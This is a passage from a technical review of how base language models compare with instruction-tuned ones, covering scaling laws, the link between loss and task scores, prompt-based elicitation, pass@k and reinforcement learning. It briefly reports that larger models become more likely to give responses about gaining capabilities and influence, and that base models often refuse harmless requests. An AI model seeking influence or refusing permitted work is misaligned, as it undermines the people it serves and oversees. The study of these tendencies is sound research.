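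Chaining the two curves predicted the average error of the 6.9B model from runs that used 20 times less compute. For the model trained on the RedPajama corpus, the prediction was within 0.05% of the true value in relative terms. Predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate. The table gives the relative prediction error for 6.9B models trained on each corpus. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

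| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 82% |

Predicting the averages accurately also took more compute than predicting the loss. Fitting the second curve took about ten times as much processor time as fitting the first, mostly because of one 1.4B model. Without that model, the error of the RedPajama prediction rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

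*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same experiments, after examining separately each of the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had evaluated. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

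The two results are compatible because one concerns an average over selected tasks and the other concerns individual tasks. Gadre and colleagues averaged 17 tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model beat chance by 10 points, which excluded tasks that small models could not do at all. Averaging then cancelled many of the remaining irregularities. The 17 included CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, although Lourie and colleagues found that its scores did not improve steadily in these experiments. A developer can use the average to choose between two general training recipes, but estimating how much pre-training would match a tuned model on one task requires the curve for that task, and most of the 46 tasks had no reliable curve.

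The trends also changed with details that seem minor. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about passages, models pre-trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than those pre-trained on C4 when the team measured loss on C4. When the team measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. The team also compared Gadre and colleagues' results with a second group's on ten shared tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA improved cleanly in the second group's experiments, which used a different number of answer options. Performance on BoolQ improved in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but showed no trend in the second group's, where the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

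Some of this irregularity comes from the tests rather than the models. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, attribute it largely to prompt formats and scoring rules. A model's probability for the right option can double without changing its accuracy if another option still ranks higher. They trained 255 models and compared three ways of asking the questions in MMLU. When the model had to choose a letter, scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss, but the best model reached 82.0% accuracy. When the model scored each answer as a continuation of the question, scale explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell to 57.7%. When the options were listed and the model scored the letter and text together, scale explained 61% and the best accuracy was 81.3%.

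With that format, they could predict MMLU loss from compute and then accuracy from MMLU loss, including for released models they had not used in the fit. This is good evidence that the 39% would rise with better tests. However, these predictions depend on finding the right format for each test and on measuring loss on the test itself instead of web text.

Knowing a model's exact loss on ordinary text would not be enough to predict its task scores accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual S-shaped curve for converting loss to score, using each model's true future loss so that any error came from the conversion. Across 66 tasks, the predictions were still off by an average of 3.56 percentage points, about as much as tuning raised LLaMA 7B's benchmark average. The errors were about four times larger for unfamiliar model families than for repeat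 runs of familiar ones.

One reason is that average loss doesn't show which predictions improved. If one token in a hundred requires arithmetic, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1, the overall loss falls by only 0.01. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast a model's scores from its early scores and its losses on individual tokens, which reduced the average error to 1.99 points. A version given only the early scores did better on eight of ten groups of tasks than one also given the average loss. The network had an advantage over the S-shaped curve because it used early scores, but both of these versions had them, so the comparison between them is fair.

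All 46 of the tasks in Gadre and colleagues' study have short or fixed answers. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* looks at tasks where the model must write a solution, using 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH and the Pythia base models. It fits

−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀·C^(−α)

with separate constants for each number of attempts k. On GSM8K with few attempts, E₀ was about 2. Since e^(−2) is about 0.14, the fitted curve levels off at a pass rate of 14% however much compute goes into pre-training. A second formula, with parameters and tokens in place of compute, gave 3.87 and a ceiling of 2%. With a few hundred attempts, both ceilings disappeared.

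These ceilings are specific to Pythia and its corpus, since the base version of GPT-4 solved 92.0% of GSM8K with examples in its prompt. Still, the pattern matters to anyone who gets only one answer. In the Pythia family, more pre-training steadily raised the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct, while the fitted curve for a single attempt flattened out.

The most stable predictor of the pass rate was the probability a model assigned to a correct reference solution. The constants in that fit barely changed when it included only models with up to about a hundred-thousandth of the largest model's compute, whereas fits based on compute needed models with up to about a hundredth. Loss on good solutions is closer than loss on general text to what the test measures, although both kinds of fit made about equally accurate final predictions.

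### Equal loss from different training text

Loss is a much better guide when the training text stays the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They related the loss on general text to the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions:

L_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

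K and κ are fitted constants, and both floors depend on the pre-training data. As loss on general text approaches its floor, loss on the task approaches its own floor, E_task, which only a different corpus can lower.

Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings barely moved the curve. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, made little difference. Changing the corpus, however, moved the curve a long way. The following figures are for Llama models with 417 million parameters, each after training on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages chosen for their educational value, C4 is a general web corpus, and the version of the Pile used here leaves out copyrighted text.

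| Loss (lower is better) | FineWeb-Edu | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on five general corpora | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.41 |
| Average on five tasks | 4.04 | 4.78 | 4.68 |
| MMLU | 2.24 | 5.33 | 4.46 |
| HellaSwag | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.26 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models predicted general text equally well, but the FineWeb-Edu model was far better at exam questions and the C4 model slightly better at everyday scenes. The Pile model had the lowest loss on general text but did worse on the tasks than the FineWeb-Edu model. Its lead on general text depended on including the Pile itself among the test corpora. If the Pile were excluded from the test, the model's average loss would be about 3.57, against 3.50 for the FineWeb-Edu model.

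The task figures are losses, not accuracies. Mamba's loss on the harder ARC questions followed the formula closely, but its accuracy never beat guessing. Equal task loss is therefore weaker evidence of equal usefulness than it seems.

Other experiments also show that the corpus matters. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions. At the same compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and a set of reasoning tasks. To address this, they weight the loss on each token by how much it reveals about a particular skill.

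In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues build on the finding about fixed data. They argue that a researcher who changes only the model can rely on loss, since equal loss should mean equal capability even when nobody can predict the capability in advance. When they checked this on tests such as ARC-Easy, the results for their two transformer designs followed the same trend. They warn that this relationship fails once the data change. Their argument qualifies the 2025 paper with the same lead author without contradicting it, because the earlier work compared models trained on different corpora and scored with different tests.

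Instruction tuning changes the training data, so the correspondence between loss and capability cannot extend to tuned models. Users can prefer a tuned model to its base model even when the tuned model has a higher loss on web text. Using that loss to place the tuned model on the base model's scaling curve would give a compute-equivalent gain below 1, as if tuning were equivalent to training with less compute.

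### When better prediction leads to a worse answer

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. Suppose a user asks a base model to complete "Actions speak louder than" with the word "thunder". A small model that hasn't learned the proverb well may copy "thunder" from the instruction. A larger model gives "words" a much higher probability, since the phrase almost always ends that way in the training corpus. This lowers its loss on the corpus but may make it less likely to do what the user asked.

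The trend can reverse again. A still larger model may learn that an instruction to change a familiar phrase is usually followed by a changed phrase. Scores on some tasks fall and then rise as models grow, so a decline between two sizes does not show that further scaling will keep lowering scores. But a line fitted to the decline cannot predict the size at which the base model matches a tuned one.

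Scale can also make unwanted behaviour more common. Held and colleagues tested their models with questions that Anthropic had written to detect risky tendencies. With more pre-training, responses related to gaining capabilities and influence became more likely, but responses in an adversarial group did not. Next-token prediction does not penalise such responses if the corpus makes them likely.

### From task scores to usefulness

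No formula connects benchmark scores to usefulness. Gadre and colleagues call their scores a proxy for users' experience and leave both real-world use and the effects of post-training for future work. The connection can be loose. Among the tuned T5 models, Flan-Alpaca did worse than Flan-T5 on benchmarks but better on writing prompts.

Usefulness also depends on the user. Held and colleagues measured how well their models predicted written English from different countries. More compute lowered the loss for every country. The gap with American English narrowed for Canada but widened for Sri Lanka and Nigeria, by between 0.3% and 0.9% for each tenfold increase in compute. The countries that fell behind had fewer English-speaking internet users. An average over all of this text would show the improvement but not the widening gaps.

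Errors compound at each step when someone uses a tuned model's score to estimate how much more compute a base model would need to match it. Suppose a base model should match the score at a loss of 2.1, and each 0.1 drop in loss adds 3 points. On the illustrative curve, going from a loss of 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 5 times the compute. If the predicted score is off by up to 3 points, the required loss is between 2.0 and 2.2, and the compute factor, starting from 2.2, is between 1 and about 50. If the curve's floor is also 1.85 instead of 1.8, the upper figure rises to about 130. This range applies only to matching a benchmark score and doesn't include uncertainty about whether users would notice the difference.

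### Base models that become harder to tune

Lower loss in the base model does not guarantee a better model even after tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before tuning, the model kept improving on every task they tested as pre-training continued to 3 trillion tokens. After tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% worse on science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pre-training.

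The checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. To remove this confounder, the team pre-trained small models from scratch on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, ending each run at a learning rate of zero. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise raised the loss on web text more in models that had been pre-trained for longer. As pre-training increased, the loss after adding noise fell at first, because the benefit of extra text outweighed this growing sensitivity, but it rose once the sensitivity outweighed the benefit.

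Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Even with the best learning rate for each of six fine-tuning tasks, longer pre-training eventually worsened the tuned model's loss on web text for four of them. For two of them, it worsened the loss on the fine-tuning task itself. A lower learning rate preserved what the model had learned in pre-training but left it worse at the new task.

In a simplified network with two linear layers, further pre-training can lower the loss but make the model more sensitive to later changes in its weights. The network learns the features of its data one by one, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If noise of size s then disturbs the weights of a network of width d, the feature also adds at least 2ds²σ to the loss. Once σ falls below 2ds², learning the next feature therefore adds more to the loss after the noise than it removes. Springer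 and colleagues prove a related result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task, though real transformers are far more complicated than this network.

The finding concerns extreme over-training. By the end of training, OLMo-1B had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 recommended by the Chinchilla rule. The team saw no such harm in 7B OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. A developer who scales parameters and text together would stay far below both figures. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, more pre-training made later reinforcement learning more effective.

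Later work suggests that the training recipe is partly responsible. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links the harm to sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. At a constant learning rate η, sharpness grows to about 2/η and stays near that value. Developers normally lower η during pre-training, which lets sharpness rise further, and halving η doubles the limit. Checkpoints from five language models did become more sensitive to random noise as pre-training went on. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes changes to pre-training that keep sharpness down and tests them on models of 60 million parameters. If these changes also work on larger models, developers could keep the benefit of long pre-training without making the model harder to tune.

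## Getting tuned behaviour from a base model by prompting and sampling

A base model that answers a request badly may lack the ability to answer well, or it may have the ability but be more likely to write something else. More pre-training is an obvious remedy in the first case. In the second, the task is to elicit the ability, and a prompt or a different way of choosing tokens may be enough. If a one-page prompt closes most of the gap between a base model and a tuned one, it is misleading to say that tuning is equivalent to using a thousand times the compute, because closing the gap wouldn't require that compute.

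### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested how small a change could make a base model answer requests. They left the weights of Meta's Llama-2-7B as they were and wrote three rules that adjust its output probabilities. At every step, the rules give each possible next token w a score s(w), and its new probability is proportional to

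p(w|x)·exp(s(w))

where x is the text so far. Ideal RLHF has the same form, with r/β in place of the score, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. Relative to a token that scores zero, a score of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as likely, and a score of −1 makes it 2.7 times less likely. The rules are:

1. The token that ends the answer gains 0.06 points for every token already written. After 100 tokens its score is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times as likely.
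2. Fifteen tokens have fixed scores. "I" loses 5 points and "should" loses 6, because base models often used such words to refuse harmless requests. Symbols from the tags that separate the user's turn from the model's lose 4. Seven tokens, mostly formatting marks such as list dashes and line breaks, gain 1.
3. Every token that has already appeared in the answer loses 1.5 points, which discourages repetition.

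None of the rules takes the question into account.

The comparison model was a copy of Llama-2-7B that the team had fine-tuned on LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen requests and answers. A language model judged the pairs of answers, with a correction for length, and two equally good models would each win 50%. The base model won 2.4% of comparisons without the rules and 24.4% with them. Its win rate fell to 10.4% when only the stopping rule was removed, 14.3% without the repetition penalty and 16.3% without the fixed scores.

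The rules closed about 70% of the gap, as measured by the logistic formula used for reward models. They could hardly have closed all of it, because they make the same adjustments whether the user wants a recipe or a proof. Hewitt and colleagues print three of the resulting answers. All are coherent, but they consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good. Meta's own chat model, which also went through RLHF, might have been a tougher comparison.

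The remaining gap may not reflect ability added by tuning. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers with the requests deleted could teach it what a good answer looks like, but not which answer belongs to which request. The resulting model still won 43.3% of comparisons, so the link between request and answer must have come mostly from pre-training. In a direct test, the untuned model gave a request's real answer a higher probability than a good answer to another request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. The base model could already distinguish the answers, but it gave other kinds of text higher probabilities than either.

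Even fine-tuning on maths word problems alone raised the win rate to 23.7%, and poems alone raised it to 22.9%. Fine-tuning on chess games left it at 2.1%, because the model then answered almost everything with chess moves. Meta may have included instruction data in Llama-2's pre-training text, which would make these results less surprising. However, answer-only training similarly raised OLMo-7B's win rate, from 4.7% to 43.7%, and that model's developers had not intentionally included instruction data. The team tested the three rules only on Llama-2.

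### A prompt worth thousands of times the size

Most users cannot edit a model's output probabilities, but they can write a prompt. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called URIAL, which consists of general instructions for an assistant and three worked examples, 671 words in all. The example answers are written in the style of ChatGPT. They open by engaging with the question, usually list numbered points and end with a short summary.

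The idea came from comparing base and tuned models token by token. Llama-2-7B-chat answered 1,000 requests, and the team checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The differences were mostly near the start of the answer and in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

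These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written. A 250-token answer would still contain about 20 tokens outside the base model's top three, and an early one can determine whether the question gets answered at all. Hewitt and colleagues similarly argue that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet finding and correcting the other 5% could be very complicated.

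URIAL's results are better evidence. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Base, no examples | Base with URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The Llama-2 scores show that expressing an elicitation gap as a factor of model size can be misleading. Without examples, the base model's score rose by only 0.43 from 7B to 70B. Under the log-linear formula, tuning the 7B model is therefore equivalent to making it 10^(1.57/0.43), or about 4,500, times larger. By the same calculation, adding the prompt is equivalent to making it about 2,100 times larger. But with the prompt, the base model scores 4.33 at 7B and 4.74 at 70B. The tuned 7B model scores 4.47, which by interpolation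 is equivalent to a prompted base model only about 2.2 times larger. The tuned 7B model's lead over the prompted one came almost entirely from safety, on which they scored 5.00 and 4.29.

### Where the prompt falls short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on newer models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* and got less favourable results. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10 and every request has a follow-up.

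| Model | First answer: base with URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: base with URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompting beat tuning on the first answer for only two of the nine pairs of models compared, Llama-2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B. Lin and colleagues had used both of these models. Even the prompted base version of GPT-4 scored below the tuned Llama-3 8B on both the first and second answers.

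The size factor on first answers also grew between generations. The tuned Llama-2 7B scored between the two prompted Llama-2 base models, and interpolation gives a factor of 5.6. The tuned Llama-3 8B beat the prompted 70B model, so its factor is more than 8.75. Extending a straight line would put it at about 37. Meta's post-training had probably improved, and three examples in the prompt could not reproduce its effects.

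The follow-up scores show why such factors should not be taken literally. Prompted Llama-3 gained only 0.44 points on follow-ups from 8B to 70B, and extrapolating from that gain to the tuned 8B model's score gives a scaling factor of more than 800,000. But URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended them into two-turn conversations, the follow-up score of Llama-3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, a much larger gain than Llama-3 got from the increase in size. Adding three two-turn examples to the original prompt, in a separately labelled group, raised the score to 6.71, which closed more than half of the gap to the tuned version's 7.73.

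Part of URIAL's success came from settings outside the prompt. Lin and colleagues always chose the most likely token after applying a repetition penalty similar to Hewitt and colleagues' third rule. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt. The tuned version scored about the same under every setting. Tuning makes good answers robust to the sampling settings, whereas a "plain" base model's score depends heavily on choices that papers often don't explain.

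Most of the benefit came from the answers in the prompt, as in Hewitt and colleagues' training experiment. Llama-3.1 8B scored 6.25 on first answers with no examples and 6.95 with URIAL's three examples. It scored 6.83 with only the examples' answers, 4.48 with only their questions, and 3.73 with answers taken from unrelated kinds of question.

Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30, though fine-tuning kept improving with more data. Choosing the examples carefully helped more. A search through 100 candidates found three extra examples that raised Llama-3.1 8B to 7.81, less than half a point below the tuned version. However, the search picked examples by the benchmark scores they produced, so some of this gain may not carry over to other requests.

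### Inherited strengths and weaknesses

If tuning mainly elicits what pre-training has taught, tuned models should do well on the same tasks as their base models. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested this in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, a study in which they instruction-tuned 90 models from Llama-2 and Mistral base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They compared the tuned models' results with those of the base models, which had worked examples of each task in the prompt, and found a significant correlation across tasks. They conclude that pre-training data limit tuned models much as they limit base models, though the choice of tuning tasks also matters.

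A correlation does not show that prompting is as good as tuning. If tuning added 20 points on every task, the correlation would be perfect and the tuned models would still be far better. Bigoulaeva and colleagues avoid comparing the scores directly because the tuned models had seen much more task data. Some tasks are also easier for any model, which would produce some correlation even between unrelated models. The study supports the view that tuned models inherit much of their pattern of strengths and weaknesses from their base models, but it does not show how much of a tuned model's advantage a prompt can recover.

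### What twenty tries measure

Drawing many answers can reveal an ability that a base model shows only occasionally. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The model's pass@20 is 88%, but a user who asks once gets a correct answer 10% of the time. A user who asks 20 times gets about two correct answers and 18 wrong ones, and has to work out which are correct. A program that checks answers can do this, as unit tests often can for code. Majority voting fails if any wrong answer is more common than the right one.

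Pass@k can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a reliable model always solves 70 of 100 problems and never solves the other 30, while an erratic model has a 10% chance of solving each of the 100.

| Model | One try | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 70% | 70% |
| Erratic | 10% | 88% |

Most users would choose the reliable model, even though the erratic one can reach more of the answers.

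### Base and tuned models at twenty tries

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. All scores are pass@20, so they don't measure how often a single answer is right. The table gives the base model's score and then the tuned model's, in per cent. Math-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH.

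| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, 8 examples | Math-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-3B | 56.7 / 61.9 | 73.9 / 81.3 | 29.0 / 67.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 | 88.8 / 78.0 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 | 52.6 / 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 89.8 / 95.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 | 93.8 / 94.2 |

On GSM8K, the three largest base models outscored their tuned versions by 27 to 33 points with no examples in the prompt and by 1 to 4 points with eight. On Math-500, tuning helped small models greatly, raising LLaMA3-3B from 29.0% to 67.2% and SmolLM-3B from 72.0% to 86.2%. The base and tuned versions of Kimi-K2, the largest model, differed by 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500.

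The sampling methods favoured the base models. For each base model, Munjal and colleagues took the 20 most likely first tokens and let the model continue from each, so all 20 answers began differently. They sampled the tuned models' answers at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so lowering T makes the most likely token more dominant. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.05 cuts the second one's chance to about 1 in 3,300. A tuned model's 20 answers must often have been nearly identical, which would put its pass@20 close to its single-answer score. The team left a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

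The method of extracting answers also differed between base and tuned models. A base model could write freely, and a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model then copied the first final answer from its text without seeing the question. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, and a repair program fixed some of the malformed output. The low GSM8K scores without examples look more like a problem with this set-up than a lack of mathematical ability. The tuned Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, scored 67.6%, while a tuned Qwen3 with 0.6 billion scored 84.8%. Eight worked examples brought Kimi-K2 to 95.8%, so in this experiment it was the tuned model, rather than a base model, that needed better elicitation.

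The results also depended on the grader. The base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points on Math-500 with one automatic grader and by 0.8 points with another. LLaMA3-3B's gain from tuning was large under both, at 38.2 and 30.6 points. Even so, that gain is hard to convert into an equivalent increase in model size. The tuned 3B model beat the 70B base model, but it also beat the tuned 70B model, so something other than size must explain part of the result.

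On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, six of the eight base models beat their instruction-tuned counterparts when the prompt contained no examples. These results deserve less weight because the published scores of two 3B base models are identical in six of seven categories, which suggests a copying error.

### Reinforcement learning and the reach of the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They used the same prompts and sampling settings for both, which makes the comparison fairer. In mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning alone. In programming and visual reasoning, most of the starting models had already had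 some tuning, so those results are weaker evidence about base models.

The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On a set of problems from the Minerva study, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. In a separate training run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

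Yue and colleagues' explanation is that training shifts probability towards solutions that the base model could already write. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100%, but more also had a success rate of zero. The base model also gave high probabilities to solutions written by the trained model, although this check used only two problems. Shen and colleagues found something similar in chess, where reinforcement learning did almost nothing for their larger models' scores when the models were allowed 16 attempts.

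A model given many tries may guess the right number, so the team read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of tries. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a harder competition test, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the base model relied more on guessing than the trained model did.

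Supervised fine-tuning can add ability as well as elicit it, at least when the training examples contain methods that the base model rarely or never uses. When DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on solutions written by its much stronger R1 model, the tuned model beat the base model however many tries each was given.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do the same. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding for standard methods and traces it to the training signal. The model learns from its own attempts, so a problem it never solves gives it no successful solution to reinforce. A problem with a 1% success rate yields at least one success only 8% of the time with 8 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used, and 28% of the time with 32. When Yue and colleagues raised the number to 32, pass@k improved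 slightly, but the base model still scored higher when k was large. The 2026 paper argues that a curriculum, usually a progression from easier to harder problems, can take a model past this limit. Yue and colleagues also left open whether a model trained with much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the base model.

Their results also show that much of the base model's ability remained unused after training. With six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained model's single-try score stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 tries. The base model may be the better choice for someone who has a reliable checker and can generate 256 answers, but the trained model is clearly better for someone who needs one answer.

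### Tasks with many steps

These experiments test single answers or two-turn exchanges, whereas an agent may have to take dozens of actions, such as editing files or searching the web, and respond to the result of each. Prompted base models scored low on follow-up turns, which is another reason for caution about applying these results to agents, although better examples raised the scores. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for interactive agents, as well as for coding and mathematics. Yue and colleagues suggest that training a model through repeated interaction with an environment could teach it abilities that current reinforcement learning does not.

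Small differences in reliability also matter more in long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 independent steps and one mistake ruins it. A tuned model that gets 99% of steps right succeeds 61% of the time, while a prompted base model that gets 95% right succeeds only 8% of the time. If the base model had 20 fresh attempts, it would succeed at least once in about 80% of cases. Retrying would help with a program that runs in a test environment, but an agent cannot take back an email or a payment from a failed attempt.

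## How the gains from fine-tuning grow with data, compute and model size

A tuned model's lead over its base model depends on how much tuning it had. Suppose each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds 10 points to a base model's score. If light tuning also adds 10 points, its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10, because the base model would need 10 times the pre-training compute to match it. If heavier tuning of the same model adds 20 points, the CEG is 100. Most published CEGs describe a model that its developers tuned once, so they don't show whether more tuning would raise the CEG or where the gains stop.

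### Style, reasoning and the number of examples

Zhou and colleagues, who assembled the LIMA dataset in 2023, thought the gains stop early. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is that a model learns almost everything it knows in pre-training and that tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering, for which about 1,000 good examples are enough. Their experiments were mostly on open-ended chat, and judges compared pairs of answers.

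Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the idea on benchmarks. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples, in most cases up to several thousand. The tasks were school maths, programming, following detailed instructions, and "multihop" questions, which take several steps to answer. Scores followed a power law:

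P ∝ D^(1/b)

The score P grows with the number of examples D as P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a fitted constant, so each doubling of the examples multiplies the score by 2^(1/b). This law can hold only over a limited range, since no score can exceed 100%.

In Li and colleagues' experiments with synthetic maths problems, each doubling of the number of problems multiplied LLaMA-2 7B's score by an average of about 1.07 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH, though some of the improvement may come from the quality of GPT-4 Turbo's solutions.

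To see what the models learned from the extra examples, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the Llama-3 models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes had largely leveled off after 100 examples, as the LIMA view predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept decreasing as the training set grew to its full size.

They also compared two copies of Llama-3 8B, one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o judged which copy gave the better answer.

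| Test | Accuracy: LIMA | Accuracy: task examples | Wins: LIMA | Wins: task examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On at least 32% of the GSM8K problems, the copy tuned on maths was right and the LIMA copy was wrong. The judge almost never preferred the maths copy, so it must have failed to choose the correct answer on nearly all of those problems. The LIMA copy wrote like a chatbot, while the maths copy wrote terse chains of sub-questions. Someone who measured only win rates would have concluded that 1,000 general examples were enough.

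Tuning can also help a model use facts that are absent from the tuning data. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's stated cut-off date. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After training on multihop questions that contained none of this news, it answered 32% correctly. Some of the news may have been in the pre-training text despite the cut-off date, or the tuned model may have guessed better. The gain is consistent with elicitation, though it came from thousands of examples instead of a handful.

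### Adding a small model's tuning to a large base model

A small tuned model differs from a large base model in both size and fine-tuning. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to vary the two separately. In the formula for ideal RLHF, the reward reweights the base model's probabilities. This formula can be inverted, so the ratio of any tuned model's probabilities to its base model's defines an implied reward, even if the developers used only supervised fine-tuning.

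Emulated fine-tuning takes this ratio from a small pair of models and applies it to a large base model, one token at a time:

log p(w|x) = log B(w|x) + [log t(w|x) − log b(w|x)] − log Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token and x is the text so far. B is the large base model's probability, b is the small base model's and t is the small tuned model's. The term in square brackets is what tuning changed, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

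Suppose a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and the small and large base models both tend to give his year of birth. Suppose also that only the large model has learned the city.

| Answer | Small base | Small tuned | Large base | Emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His year of birth | 60% | 2% | 60% | 2% |
| Paris (correct) | 20% | 49% | 36% | 88% |
| A wrong city | 20% | 49% | 4% | 10% |

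Tuning made the small model 30 times less likely to give a year and about 2.5 times more likely to give either city. Applying these changes to the large base model produces an answer that none of the three models would give reliably.

Mitchell and colleagues tried both mixtures with Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon models. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the large base models had 65 to 180 billion. GPT-4 graded answers to everyday requests and to questions from a Reddit forum. In the table, 0% is the small tuned model's score and 100% is the large tuned model's.

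| Mixture | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model, small model's tuning | 30% | 67% |
| Small base model, large model's tuning | 73% | 31% |

Scaling up pre-training mainly improved factual accuracy, while scaling up fine-tuning mainly improved helpfulness. This agrees with Kirstain and colleagues' finding that labelled examples teach a model a method but not the facts it is missing. If a user's main complaint is that a model ignores the request, a larger base model would be a poor substitute for fine-tuning.

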